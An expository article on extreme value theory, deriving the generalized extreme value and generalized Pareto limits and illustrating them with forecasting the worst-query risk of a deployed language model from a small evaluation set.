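# Limit theorems behind extreme value extrapolation: block maxima and peaks over threshold

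## What problem do these theorems solve?

Extreme value theory is the part of probability and statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a data set. Hydrologists use it to estimate floods higher than any on record, and insurers use it for losses larger than any they have paid. Studying the largest values is enough, because the minimum of a set of numbers is minus the maximum of their negatives.

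A company testing a new language model might put 1,000 queries to it and give each query a risk score, a number that rises with the danger of a harmful answer. After release, the model will serve one billion queries of the same kind, and the company wants to know the highest risk score among them. These sizes are realistic. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and the traffic of deployed models at billions a day.

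### A risk score for each query

Counting failures would not help much here. Suppose the staff draw one response to each of the 1,000 queries and find nothing harmful. The true failure rate could be zero, but it could also be three in a thousand, since a test at that rate would still find no failures about one time in twenty. At that rate, a billion queries would produce about three million failures.

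Jones and colleagues therefore score each query by its elicitation probability p, the probability that a response sampled from the model shows a chosen target behaviour, such as giving usable instructions for a dangerous chemical. Language models pick their words partly at random, so a query might get 99 refusals and one harmful answer in 100 tries, which would put p at about 0.01. The researchers estimated p either by sampling many responses to the same query and counting the share that showed the behaviour, or by fixing one harmful sentence in advance and computing the model's probability of producing exactly that sentence. The second method takes far less compute. Many queries that looked safe on a single try had a small but nonzero p.

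Jones and colleagues call the largest p among n queries the worst-query risk. It does not capture all of the danger, since a billion queries with p = 10⁻⁸ each would yield about ten harmful responses although no single query stands out. But the few worst queries often account for much of the risk, so the worst one is the natural place to begin.

### Why the sample alone cannot answer

The worst score among the 1,000 tested queries almost certainly underestimates the worst score among the billion future ones. If nothing sets the tested queries apart, the worst score overall is equally likely to belong to any query, so the chance that it belongs to one of the 1,000 is about one in a million. On average, about a million future queries will score higher than any tested query.

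Some definitions make the difficulty exact. The distribution function F(x) is the probability that a score is at most x. The survival function S(x) = 1 − F(x) is the probability that a score exceeds x. A quantile reverses the question: the quantile at level 0.5, the median, is the value that a score stays below half the time. For extremes the useful version is the tail quantile Q(n), the value that one observation in n exceeds:

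S(Q(n)) = 1/n.

Textbooks often use another symbol for this level, such as bₙ in Smith and Weissman's *Extreme Values*. Jones and colleagues forecast the worst-query risk as the tail quantile of the elicitation probabilities, so the staff's question becomes a question about Q(1,000,000,000).

The empirical distribution function of 1,000 scores is the share of the sample at or below x. The matching survival function falls in steps of 1/1,000. It equals 1/1,000 just below the largest score and zero from that score upwards. The empirical distribution gives a fair estimate of Q(10) and a rougher one of Q(100), but for every n above 1,000 its estimate of Q(n) is the largest score in the sample. Drawing a billion values at random from the 1,000 would not help, since no draw can exceed that score.

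How far Q(n) moves beyond the sample depends entirely on the part of S that the sample does not reach. Suppose n increases from a thousand to a billion. If S(x) = exp(−x), the exponential distribution, then Q(n) = ln n, which rises from 6.9 to 20.7. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then Q(n) = 1 − 1/n, which rises by less than 0.001. If S(x) = 1/x for x above 1, then Q(n) = n, which grows a millionfold.

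Fitting a familiar curve to all 1,000 scores and reading the tail off it can give badly wrong answers, as Davison (2022) shows in *Statistics of Extremes*. He scaled several bell-shaped distributions so that each puts 5% of its probability outside ±1.96. They included the normal distribution and Student's t with 20 degrees of freedom, which looks almost the same but has slightly heavier tails. Beyond ±3 the t distribution has 1.7 times the probability of the normal. In a sample of 1,000 that means four or five values instead of two or three, a difference that chance easily produces. Beyond ±6 the ratio is 1,589, so among a billion values the normal curve predicts about two and the t curve about 3,100. Davison's third curve, the Cauchy distribution, is millions of times more likely than the normal to go beyond ±6, but it is less worrying because it would put about 32 of the 1,000 scores beyond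 ±3, enough to show that the data aren't normal.

### The distribution of a maximum

Probability theory does have an exact formula for the largest of n values. Write X₁, …, Xₙ for the scores and Mₙ for the largest of them. Suppose that the scores are independent and identically distributed, or iid. Independent means that knowing some of the scores tells one nothing about the others, and identically distributed means that the same F applies to each. Now Mₙ is at most x exactly when every single score is at most x. Independence turns the probability of that joint event into a product, and since all the scores share one F, all the factors are equal:

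P(Mₙ ≤ x) = P(X₁ ≤ x) × … × P(Xₙ ≤ x) = F(x)ⁿ.

At x = Q(n), the right-hand side is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is close to 1/e, or 0.37, for large n. The worst of n scores therefore exceeds Q(n) about 63% of the time, so Q(n) is a slightly low forecast of the maximum. The median of Mₙ is near Q(1.44n).

The formula, like the theorems in their basic form, assumes iid data, but real queries may cluster or change over time. One user may send twenty variants of the same jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's safety training. The mix of queries also drifts. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) presents usage data in which people use ChatGPT for a broader range of tasks over time. Jones and colleagues assumed that test and deployment queries come from one distribution and left shifts between the two to later work, while noting that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model.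 Statisticians have better tools for clustering than for drift. Mhalla's *Extreme Value Theory* (2025) points to a wide-ranging theory for short-term dependence, whereas analysts have to build trends into the model themselves.

Even with perfectly iid queries, the formula is of little use to the staff, because they do not know F where it matters. When S(x) is small,

F(x)ⁿ = (1 − S(x))ⁿ ≈ exp(−n·S(x)),

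and the exponent multiplies any error in S(x) by n. Let x be the true Q(n) for n = one billion, so that S(x) is one billionth and the worst score stays below x with probability 0.37. Suppose an estimate of S(x) is too high by one in a million. That is a far finer error than 1,000 scores allow, since their estimate moves in steps of one in a thousand. The exponent changes from −1 to −1,001, and the formula now makes it practically impossible for the worst score to stay below x.

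A proportional error in S(x) has a smaller effect. Overstating S(x) by a tenth only lowers the probability from 0.37 to 0.33, and doubling it gives 0.14. The staff could tolerate errors of that size, but 1,000 scores do not determine S(x) to within any useful factor when it is near one in a billion. Curves that agree closely over the whole sample can differ a thousandfold there, as the normal and the t do.

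### Two ways to keep only the extremes

Extreme value methods model only the extreme observations, because the bulk of the data has little bearing on the tail. There are two standard ways to select these observations. The block-maxima method divides the data into blocks of equal length and keeps the largest value in each. The peaks-over-threshold method fixes a high threshold u and records the excess of each observation above it, which is the amount by which the observation exceeds u. Here are twelve scores in order of arrival, with blocks of four and a threshold of 4.

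| Block | Scores | Block maximum | Excesses over 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1, 3.4, 1.7, 5.9 | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2.8, 4.6, 4.9, 1.2 | 4.9 | 0.6, 0.9 |
| 3 | 3.0, 2.5, 0.8, 3.7 | 3.7 | none |

Both methods keep three of the twelve scores, but not the same three. The block method drops 4.6, the third largest score, because 4.9 is in the same block, and it keeps 3.7 because that is the largest score in its block. The threshold method keeps the three largest scores, whatever order they arrived in.

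Both reductions lead back to the original question. Let G be the distribution function of the maximum of one block. The maximum of k blocks is at most x when all k block maxima are, so its distribution function is G(x)ᵏ, by the same argument as before. If the staff cut their 1,000 scores into 20 blocks of 50, the billion future queries make up 20 million such blocks. For the threshold method the link is a product:

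S(x) = S(u) × P(X − u > x − u, given X > u).

The first factor is easy to estimate. In the twelve-number example, the estimate is 3/12. If 50 of the 1,000 scores exceed u, it is 0.05, and the second factor must be 2 × 10⁻⁸ for S(x) to equal one billionth. We cannot find that x from the fifty excesses alone, because the smallest nonzero value of their empirical survival function is 1/50, which is a million times too high.

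For nearly all the continuous distributions in common use, the distribution of block maxima approaches the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution as the blocks grow longer, and the distribution of excesses over a threshold approaches the related generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) as the threshold rises. The staff can therefore approximate the unknown curve beyond the data with a formula that has three unknown parameters for the GEV or two for the GPD, and estimate those parameters from the extremes they have. The maxima must be rescaled as n grows, because otherwise F(x)ⁿ tends to 0 wherever F(x) is below 1 and equals 1 everywhere else, a limit that de Haan (2012), in *Introduction to Extreme Value Theory*, calls "not very interesting".

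The limit theorems hold only approximately for blocks of 50 or for a threshold that one score in twenty exceeds. Longer blocks and higher thresholds improve the approximation, which reduces bias, but they leave fewer data points to fit, which increases variance. Choosing the best threshold is still an open problem, according to *Intensity-Based Estimation of Extreme Value Models for Highly Censored Data* (2026).

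Even with the right family of curves, a long extrapolation can be very imprecise. Mhalla fitted the GEV distribution to the largest daily rainfall in each of 48 years in south-west England and computed return levels. The k-year return level is the amount that the yearly maximum exceeds in one year out of k, which is the tail quantile Q(k) of the yearly maxima. The ten-year estimate was 66 mm, with a 95% confidence interval from 57 to 74, and the thousand-year estimate was 140 mm, with an interval from 58 to 222. The lower end of the second interval is below the ten-year estimate, which cannot be right for a rarer event. This happens because the interval relies on a symmetric normal approximation, but it is also a fair sign of how little one can learn about a millennium from 48 maxima. In general, one can estimate the maximum of far more future observations than one has seen, but the uncertainty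 "generally grows alarmingly", in the words of *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020). A thousand years is about 21 times the length of the rainfall record, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion is an extrapolation by a factor of a million.

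## Why can the largest value of a large sample follow only one family of distributions?

Analysts fit the same three-parameter GEV formula to the maxima of quantities as different as river levels, insurance losses and risk scores. A theorem about the distribution F(x)ⁿ of the largest of n independent values justifies this. As n grows, the shape of this distribution either converges to a member of the GEV family or does not converge at all.

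### Rescaling the maximum

Because F(x)ⁿ by itself tends only to 0 or 1, mathematicians follow the maximum Mₙ as it moves towards the upper endpoint of F, the largest value that the distribution can produce, and adjust the magnification. They study

(Mₙ − bₙ)/aₙ,

where bₙ is a real number that tracks where the maximum tends to lie and aₙ is a positive number that tracks how widely it varies from one sample of size n to another. These normalizing constants depend on n and on F, but not on the observed data. Since (Mₙ − bₙ)/aₙ is at most x exactly when Mₙ is at most aₙx + bₙ, the formula for the distribution of a maximum gives

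P((Mₙ − bₙ)/aₙ ≤ x) = F(aₙx + bₙ)ⁿ.

The question is whether some choice of aₙ and bₙ makes the right-hand side approach a non-degenerate distribution function G, meaning one that does not put all its probability on a single point.

### Three limits worked by hand

Because F(x)ⁿ is approximately exp(−n·S(x)), F(aₙx + bₙ)ⁿ approaches e^(−τ) if n·S(aₙx + bₙ) approaches some number τ. Feidt (2013) proved in *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* that F(u)ⁿ and exp(−n·S(u)) never differ by more than S(u), so the error is at most 0.001 when u is the tail quantile Q(1,000).

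Take the exponential distribution, with S(x) = e^(−x) for positive x. Its tail quantile is Q(n) = ln n, so bₙ = ln n is a natural choice, and aₙ = 1 will do for the scale. Then S(x + ln n) = e^(−x)/n, and

F(x + ln n)ⁿ = (1 − e^(−x)/n)ⁿ → exp(−e^(−x)).

The limit is the Gumbel distribution, which allows every real value of x.

For the Pareto distribution, S(x) = x^(−α) for x above 1, where α is a positive number and a smaller α means a heavier tail. This time no shift is necessary. With bₙ = 0 and aₙ = n^(1/α), S(aₙx) = x^(−α)/n, and for positive x

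F(n^(1/α)·x)ⁿ = (1 − x^(−α)/n)ⁿ → exp(−x^(−α)).

This is the Fréchet distribution, which gives no probability to negative values. *Weak Convergence (IA). Sequences of Random Vectors* (2016) contains the same derivations for exponential and Pareto data.

The uniform distribution has F(x) = x between 0 and 1. Its maximum cannot exceed 1, so one measures the distance below 1 by setting bₙ = 1 and aₙ = 1/n. For negative x,

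F(1 + x/n)ⁿ = (1 + x/n)ⁿ → e^x,

and for x at or above 0 the limit is 1. This is a Weibull distribution, whose general form is exp(−(−x)^α) for negative x, here with α = 1. It is the mirror image of the Weibull distribution that engineers use for the lifetimes of components, which has a lowest possible value instead of a highest one, and de Haan uses the name "reverse-Weibull" for it.

The three cases differ most in how the spread of the maximum changes. For each distribution, the table gives the interval that contains the maximum 90% of the time, with a 5% chance that the maximum falls below it and a 5% chance that it falls above.

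| Distribution of the values | Largest of 1,000 | Largest of a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 5.8 to 9.9 | 19.6 to 23.7 |
| Pareto, α = 1 | 334 to 19,500 | 334 million to 19.5 billion |
| Uniform on 0 to 1 | 0.9970 to 0.99995 | 0.999999997 to 0.99999999995 |

The exponential interval moves up by 13.8 and keeps its width of 4.1. The Pareto interval becomes a million times wider and the uniform interval about a million times narrower.

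### The theorem

Let X₁, X₂, … be independent random variables with a common distribution function F. Suppose that there are constants aₙ > 0 and bₙ for which F(aₙx + bₙ)ⁿ converges, as n grows, to a non-degenerate distribution function G at every point where G is continuous. Then there are numbers μ, σ > 0 and ξ such that

G(x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

at every x for which the square bracket is positive. Where the bracket is zero or negative, G(x) is 0 if ξ is positive and 1 if ξ is negative. For ξ = 0 the formula stands for its limit, exp{−exp(−(x − μ)/σ)}. The result bears the names of Ronald Fisher, Leonard Tippett and Boris Gnedenko, and many textbooks call it the extremal types theorem.

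The theorem assumes that suitable constants exist, and for some familiar distributions they do not. One example is the geometric distribution, which describes the number of coin tosses up to the first head. The maximum of a sample from it is always a whole number, and the gaps between whole numbers never become small relative to the spread of the maximum, however large the sample. The theorem also does not give the value of ξ or the sample size at which the limit becomes a usable approximation.

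It also applies only to linear changes of scale. If X has a Pareto distribution with index α, then ln X has an exponential distribution with rate α, so taking logarithms of the data turns a Fréchet limit into a Gumbel limit. The shape ξ therefore depends on the scale of measurement, and redefining a score can change its ξ.

### Splitting the sample into blocks

The proof uses the fact that the largest value of a sample is also the largest of its block maxima. A sample of nk values is divided into k blocks of n values each, with k fixed as n grows. The maximum of the whole sample can then be rescaled with the normalizing constants for n values or with those for nk values.

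With the constants aₙₖ and bₙₖ, which suit a sample of size nk, its distribution converges to G, simply because nk is a sample size that grows without limit. With aₙ and bₙ, which suit a single block, its distribution function is

F(aₙx + bₙ)ⁿᵏ = [F(aₙx + bₙ)ⁿ]ᵏ → G(x)ᵏ.

The same maximum thus has two limits, G and Gᵏ, on two linear scales.

The proof now needs the convergence-of-types theorem, which *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011) calls the major tool of the argument. Two distributions are of the same type if a shift and a stretch turn one into the other. The theorem states that if a sequence of random variables has non-degenerate limits on two linear scales, the relation between the scales converges to a fixed linear one. That relation turns one limit into the other, so the two limits are of the same type.

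*Extreme Value Distribution Project* gives the proof in small steps, comparing the two scales through the ratio of their stretching constants and the offset between their shifts.

- If the ratio grew without bound, the values on one scale would spread out for ever, and no limit could exist there.
- If the ratio shrank to zero, the values would crowd into a single point, and the limit would be degenerate.
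- If the offset drifted off to infinity, the probability would eventually leave every bounded interval.

Because both limit distributions exist and neither is degenerate, the ratio and the offset stay bounded, and the ratio stays away from zero. Every subsequence therefore has a further subsequence along which both numbers converge, and their limiting values define a linear map from one limit distribution to the other. Only one linear map can do this, because matching two different quantiles fixes its slope and intercept. The limiting values are therefore the same for all these subsequences, so the ratio and the offset converge along the whole sequence.

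Applied to the block argument, this means that aₙₖ/aₙ approaches some number Aₖ, that (bₙₖ − bₙ)/aₙ approaches some number Bₖ, and that

G(Aₖx + Bₖ)ᵏ = G(x) for every x and every k.

A distribution is max-stable if the largest of k independent draws from it has the same distribution as a single draw, apart from a shift and a change of scale. *The Extremal types theorem*, a set of lecture notes, gives the shift and scale constants for the three limits.

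| Limit | Distribution function | Stretch Aₖ | Shift Bₖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | exp(−e^(−x)) | 1 | ln k |
| Fréchet | exp(−x^(−α)), x > 0 | k^(1/α) | 0 |
| Weibull | exp(−(−x)^α), x < 0 | k^(−1/α) | 0 |

The hand-worked examples agree with the table. For exponential data, aₙₖ/aₙ = 1 and bₙₖ − bₙ = ln(nk) − ln n = ln k, and for uniform data, aₙₖ/aₙ = 1/k.

Conversely, every non-degenerate max-stable distribution G is a possible limit. If the data come from G, their maximum, rescaled with the constants Aₙ and Bₙ, has distribution G exactly at every sample size. Finding all possible limits therefore means finding all max-stable distributions, which is the approach Leadbetter, Lindgren and Rootzén (1983) take.

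### Solving the equation

The solutions come in three kinds, depending on Aₖ. The largest of k draws tends to exceed a single draw, so the map from x to Aₖx + Bₖ must move every value strictly inside the range of G upwards. If Aₖ = 1, the map is a shift, which moves every point up by the same amount. If Aₖ differs from 1, the map leaves exactly one point c in place. When Aₖ > 1, the map pushes points away from c, so only points above c move up, and G must have a lowest possible value. When Aₖ < 1, the map pulls points towards c, so only points below c move up, and G must have a highest possible value.

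Finding the exact formulas takes a little algebra. By considering samples whose size is the whole part of ns, one can show that the equation also holds when any positive real number s replaces k. Now define

g(x) = −ln(−ln G(x)),

which increases from −∞ to +∞ over the range of G. Raising G to the power s subtracts ln s from g, so the equation becomes

g(A(s)x + B(s)) = g(x) + ln s.

Let U be the inverse function of g, so that U(y) is the value x at which g(x) = y. In terms of U, the equation reads

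U(y + ln s) = A(s)·U(y) + B(s).

Choose s = e, so that ln s = 1. Subtracting the equation at y from the equation at y + 1 removes B and leaves

U(y + 2) − U(y + 1) = A(e)·[U(y + 1) − U(y)].

Over successive steps of length 1, the increases in U therefore form a geometric progression with the ratio A(e). Write this ratio as e^ξ. Steps of any other length h give a geometric progression with the ratio e^(ξh), and since U is an increasing function, only one form satisfies all these conditions:

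U(y) = μ + σ(e^(ξy) − 1)/ξ, or U(y) = μ + σy when ξ = 0.

Here μ is U(0) and σ is the slope of U at 0. Setting x = U(y) and solving for e^(−y) gives [1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ). Substituting this into G(x) = exp(−e^(−y)) gives the GEV formula. De Haan's proof is slightly different and uses calculus. A monotone function has a derivative somewhere, and the functional equation then gives it a derivative everywhere. This leads to a differential equation whose solutions are exponentials and, for ξ = 0, straight lines.

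The geometric progression is also the easiest way to understand ξ. In the equation for U, adding ln s to y corresponds to making the sample s times larger. To see the progression, one can repeatedly multiply the sample size by ten and note how much the tail quantile Q(n) increases each time.

- For the exponential distribution, the gain is 2.3 every time.
- For the Pareto distribution with α = 1, Q(n) goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000 to 10,000, with gains of 90, 900 and 9,000.
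- For the uniform distribution, Q(n) goes from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999, with gains of 0.09 and 0.009.

Each gain is 10^ξ times the one before, with ξ equal to 0, 1 and −1 respectively. This pattern is exact for these three distributions and approximate, once n is large, for others in the domain of attraction of a GEV distribution, meaning that their rescaled maxima converge to it.

### One formula for three limits

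The Gumbel, Fréchet and Weibull distributions look like three separate formulas mainly because the simplest constants differ from case to case. Smith and Weissman give a single recipe that works for sufficiently regular distributions with a density f: take bₙ = Q(n) and aₙ = S(bₙ)/f(bₙ). For the exponential distribution this gives ln n and 1, as before. For the Pareto distribution it gives bₙ = n^(1/α) and aₙ = n^(1/α)/α, and the calculation becomes

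F(aₙx + bₙ)ⁿ = [1 − (1 + x/α)^(−α)/n]ⁿ → exp{−(1 + x/α)^(−α)},

which is the GEV formula with μ = 0, σ = 1 and ξ = 1/α. For the uniform distribution the recipe gives bₙ = 1 − 1/n and aₙ = 1/n, and

F(aₙx + bₙ)ⁿ = [1 − (1 − x)/n]ⁿ → exp{−(1 − x)},

which is the GEV formula with ξ = −1. At x = 0 all three limits equal 1/e, the familiar chance that the largest of many values stays below Q(n).

A Fréchet distribution with index α has ξ = 1/α, and a Weibull distribution with index α has ξ = −1/α. The Gumbel distribution is the case ξ = 0. The formula is undefined there because it divides by zero, but (1 + ξz)^(−1/ξ) tends to e^(−z) as ξ approaches 0 from either side. At z = 2, for example, e^(−2) is 0.135, while the expression equals 0.162 for ξ = 0.1, 0.138 for ξ = 0.01 and 0.133 for ξ = −0.01. An analyst can therefore estimate ξ from the data over a continuous range, instead of first deciding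 which of the three types applies.

The distribution ends where the bracket 1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ reaches zero, at x = μ − σ/ξ. This endpoint is the smallest possible value if ξ is positive and the largest if ξ is negative. If ξ = 0, the distribution has no endpoint in either direction.

An analyst with real data does not know F and so cannot calculate aₙ or bₙ. This turns out not to matter for the fit. If G is the limit, then for large n

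P(Mₙ ≤ y) ≈ G((y − bₙ)/aₙ),

and the right-hand side, as a function of y, is another GEV distribution with the same ξ. When the analyst fits μ and σ to observed maxima, the estimates absorb the unknown constants. De Haan for this reason calls the shape the only important parameter of the three, since one can give the other two any values by choosing different constants.

### Longer blocks keep the same shape

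Max-stability has a direct practical use, because it tells an analyst how to go from the maxima of short blocks to those of long ones. Suppose that the maximum of one block follows a GEV distribution with parameters μ, σ and ξ. The maximum of k such blocks has the distribution function G(x)ᵏ. Raising G to the power k multiplies the exponent by k, and one can move this factor inside the bracket:

k·[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) = {k^(−ξ)·[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]}^(−1/ξ).

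Rearranging the bracket gives another GEV distribution with

σₖ = σ·k^ξ, μₖ = μ + σ(k^ξ − 1)/ξ, and the same ξ.

For ξ = 0 the scale does not change, and μₖ = μ + σ ln k.

If a river's highest level in a year follows a GEV distribution with μ = 4 metres and σ = 0.5 metres, the parameters for its highest level in ten years depend on ξ as follows.

| Shape ξ | Ten-year location μ | Ten-year scale σ |
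|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.46 m | 0.79 m |
| 0 | 5.15 m | 0.50 m |
| −0.2 | 4.92 m | 0.32 m |

Bücher and Zhou (2018), in *A horse racing between the block maxima method and the peak-over-threshold approach*, model the maxima of blocks of r observations with a location and scale that depend on r and a shape that does not. The conversion from short to long blocks is exact only if the short-block maxima follow a GEV distribution exactly. As Bücher and Zhou point out, data from a Fréchet distribution do so even in blocks of one observation. With other data, the best-fitting shape can change as the blocks grow, because the short-block maxima have not yet reached their limiting distribution.

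### Comparison with the central limit theorem

The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem describes the limiting distribution of maxima, as the central limit theorem does for averages. If the observations have mean m and finite variance v, subtracting m from the average of n of them and dividing by √(v/n) gives a quantity whose distribution approaches the standard normal as n grows. As *Minimization I.I.D. Prophet Inequality via Extreme Value Theory* (2024) explains, a finite variance is enough to guarantee that averages converge, whereas the theorem for maxima assumes that the maxima converge.

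Averages and maxima also differ in how much their limits depend on the original distribution F. Averages of exponential, uniform and Pareto values with α = 3 all approach the same bell curve once they are centred and scaled using the mean m and variance v, and no other feature of F affects the limit. The maxima of these three distributions all follow the GEV formula in the limit, but with shapes ξ of 0, −1 and 1/3 respectively, so ξ still depends on F.

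An average combines all n observations with equal weight, and their peculiarities largely cancel. The exponential distribution, for instance, has a skewness (the usual measure of asymmetry) of 2, but the average of n exponential values has a skewness of 2/√n, which is only 0.02 for n = 10,000. A maximum, by contrast, is a single observation, so nothing cancels, and a larger sample only takes it from farther out in the same tail. In the Pareto case, S(2x)/S(x) equals 2^(−α) at every x, so α has as much influence at x = 1 billion as at x = 10.

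Only the upper tail of the distribution F affects the limit. If F were changed in any way below a fixed level short of its upper endpoint, the probability that the maximum of n values falls below that level would still shrink to zero as n grows. *Extremes and Recurrence in Dynamical Systems* (2016) accordingly describes the tail as completely determining the type of the limit.

The central limit theorem gives only the normal distribution partly because it assumes finite variance. Rescaled sums of values with infinite variance can also converge, and their limits are stable distributions, for which the sum of several independent copies has the same distribution as one copy, up to a shift and a stretch. Max-stability is the same property with a maximum in place of the sum. The stable family also has a parameter for the heaviness of the tail, and assuming finite variance selects the normal distribution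 from it. No comparably mild assumption selects a single ξ for maxima. For both the exponential and uniform distributions, every positive power of X has a finite average, yet the limits for their maxima have ξ = 0 and ξ = −1, respectively.

Using the theorem therefore requires estimating ξ. All 1,000 of the company's risk scores help estimate the mean and variance needed to describe the distribution of an average, but only the largest few dozen carry much information about ξ.

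## Why do excesses over a high threshold follow the generalized Pareto distribution?

The peaks-over-threshold method models the excesses over a high threshold u with the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD). A second limit theorem, which holds for exactly the same distributions as the theorem for maxima, justifies this choice.

### Three excess distributions worked by hand

Given that a score X exceeds u, the probability that its excess is larger than y is a ratio of two values of the survival function:

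P(X − u > y, given X > u) = S(u + y)/S(u).

For the exponential distribution the ratio is e^(−(u+y))/e^(−u) = e^(−y). For the Pareto distribution it is ((u + y)/u)^(−α), and for the uniform distribution on 0 to 1 it is (1 − u − y)/(1 − u). All three are cases of one formula, the survival function of the GPD:

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ is positive, and the shape ξ can be any real number. For ξ = 0, the formula is defined as its limit, e^(−y/σ). If ξ is negative, the excess cannot be larger than −σ/ξ, where the bracket reaches zero.

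| Distribution of the scores | Survival function of the excess over u | ξ | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | e^(−y) | 0 | 1 |
| Pareto, index α | (1 + y/u)^(−α) | 1/α | u/α |
| Uniform on 0 to 1 | 1 − y/(1 − u) | −1 | 1 − u |

For each distribution, the excesses have the same ξ as the block maxima. The scale grows with the threshold u for the Pareto distribution and shrinks for the uniform. The generalized Pareto distribution has no location parameter, because excesses always start at zero.

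### The theorem

Let x* be the upper endpoint of F, which may be infinite, and let Fᵤ(y) be the probability that an excess over u is at most y. Write H(y; σ, ξ) = 1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ) for the distribution function of the GPD. If the normalized maxima of F converge to a GEV distribution with shape ξ, then there is a positive function σ(u) for which

sup |Fᵤ(y) − H(y; σ(u), ξ)| → 0 as u → x*.

Here sup is the largest gap between the two curves over all excesses y from 0 to x* − u. The convergence is therefore uniform, meaning one bound covers the whole curve. *Characterization of the tail of the distribution of earthquake magnitudes* (2008) contains the theorem in this form.

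The result is named after James Pickands, Guus Balkema and Laurens de Haan. Balkema and de Haan proved it for ξ ≥ 0 in *Residual Life Time at Great Age* (1974). Pickands proved it for every ξ in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics* (1975). He also proved the converse, that if the excesses have a GPD limit, the maxima have a GEV limit with the same ξ. He notes in the abstract that the condition on F holds for "all common continuous distribution functions". Like the condition for maxima, it fails for the geometric distribution.

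### From maxima to excesses and back

One can derive the GPD from the GEV distribution in a few lines. Suppose that F(aₙx + bₙ)ⁿ → G(x), with the constants chosen so that G is the GEV distribution with μ = 0 and σ = 1. Taking logarithms gives

n·ln F(aₙx + bₙ) → ln G(x).

Wherever G(x) is positive, the limit is finite, so ln F must shrink to zero and F must approach 1. Then −ln F is almost equal to S, as in the approximation Fⁿ ≈ exp(−n·S). Hence

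n·S(aₙx + bₙ) → −ln G(x) = (1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ).

At x = 0 the right-hand side is 1, so n·S(bₙ) → 1. Now use bₙ as the threshold and divide by the probability of exceeding it. The factor n cancels:

S(bₙ + aₙx)/S(bₙ) → (1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ).

For positive x, the left-hand side is the probability that an excess over bₙ is larger than aₙx. The excesses over bₙ therefore approximately follow a GPD with shape ξ and scale aₙ, which also measures the spread of the maximum. The same approximation holds for thresholds between bₙ and bₙ₊₁, because the distance between the two becomes negligible compared with aₙ. The convergence is uniform because distribution functions never decrease and the limit is continuous.

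Bingham and Ostaszewski (2020), in *Extremes and regular variation*, relate the limit distribution H of excesses to the limit distribution G of maxima by H(x) = 1 + ln G(x) for positive x. If G is the Gumbel distribution, G(x) = exp(−e^(−x)), then H(x) = 1 − e^(−x), which is the exponential distribution.

The argument also runs backwards. Suppose that the excesses over u, divided by σ(u), have the GPD as their limit, and choose u = Q(n). For continuous F, S(u) = 1/n, so dividing by S(u) is the same as multiplying by n, and

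n·S(Q(n) + σ(u)x) → (1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ).

The distribution of the maximum, Fⁿ, is approximately exp(−n·S), so it then approaches exp{−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)}, the GEV formula with the same ξ. This argument holds for positive x, and starting from a lower threshold such as Q(n/10) extends it to negative x.

### A light bulb that has burned for t hours

De Haan (1971), in *Weak limits of residual life times*, derived the GPD without using maxima. He imagined a light bulb that has burned for t hours and studied how much longer it will last. This residual life is the excess of the bulb's lifetime over the threshold t.

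Suppose that one measures residual life in units of a(t) hours, a length that may change with the age of the bulb, and that its survival function then approaches a limit K as t grows. For the bulb to last y more units, and after that x more of the units that suit its new age, it has to pass two tests, with limiting probabilities K(y) and K(x). De Haan showed that the new unit divided by the old one approaches some number A(y). In old units the bulb has therefore lasted y + x·A(y), and

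K(y + x·A(y)) = K(x)·K(y).

Exchanging x and y does not change the right-hand side. Since K is strictly decreasing, it follows that

y + x·A(y) = x + y·A(x),

so (A(x) − 1)/x is the same number for every x. Call it c. Then A(x) = 1 + cx, and the equation for K becomes

K(x + y + cxy) = K(x)·K(y).

If c = 0, K turns sums into products, so it must be an exponential function. For other values of c, 1 + c(x + y + cxy) = (1 + cx)(1 + cy). As a function of 1 + cx, K therefore turns products into products, so it must be a power of 1 + cx. These exponential and power functions are the GPD survival functions, with c = ξ/σ. De Haan assumed lifetimes without an upper limit, which rules out negative c. That case arises from distributions with a finite endpoint.

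He allowed a change of scale but no shift. With a shift as well, he pointed out, discrete limit distributions become possible.

### Threshold stability

The GPD has a property that corresponds to the max-stability of the GEV distribution. Suppose that the excesses over u follow a GPD exactly, and consider a higher threshold v. The probability that a score above v exceeds it by more than y is

[1 + ξ(v − u + y)/σ]^(−1/ξ) / [1 + ξ(v − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ) = [1 + ξy/(σ + ξ(v − u))]^(−1/ξ).

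The excesses over v follow a GPD too, with the same ξ and with scale

σ + ξ(v − u).

This property is called threshold stability, and Bingham and Ostaszewski note that only the GPD has it. If the scale is 2 at a threshold of 10, then at a threshold of 14 it is 3 for ξ = 0.25 and 1 for ξ = −0.25. With ξ = −0.25, the scale would reach zero at 18, the upper endpoint of the distribution.

When ξ = 0, the scale stays the same as the threshold rises. This is the memoryless property of the exponential distribution. If light bulbs have exponential lifetimes averaging 1,000 hours, one that has already burned for 5,000 hours will last another 1,000 on average. With positive ξ, a bulb's average remaining life increases with its age, and with negative ξ it decreases.

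Analysts use the property to choose a threshold by fitting the GPD at several levels and looking for one above which the estimates of ξ stay roughly constant. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* uses such a plot to support a threshold of 27 mm for daily rainfall at Maiquetía, on the Venezuelan coast. About 38 years of records contain 142 days above that level.

### The mean excess

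The mean-excess function e(u) is the average excess of the scores that exceed u. It equals the area under the survival function beyond u, divided by S(u):

e(u) = (1/S(u)) · ∫ S(x) dx, with x running from u to x*.

For a GPD with ξ below 1 the average excess is σ/(1 − ξ). Threshold stability gives the scale at any higher threshold v, so

e(v) = [σ + ξ(v − u)]/(1 − ξ).

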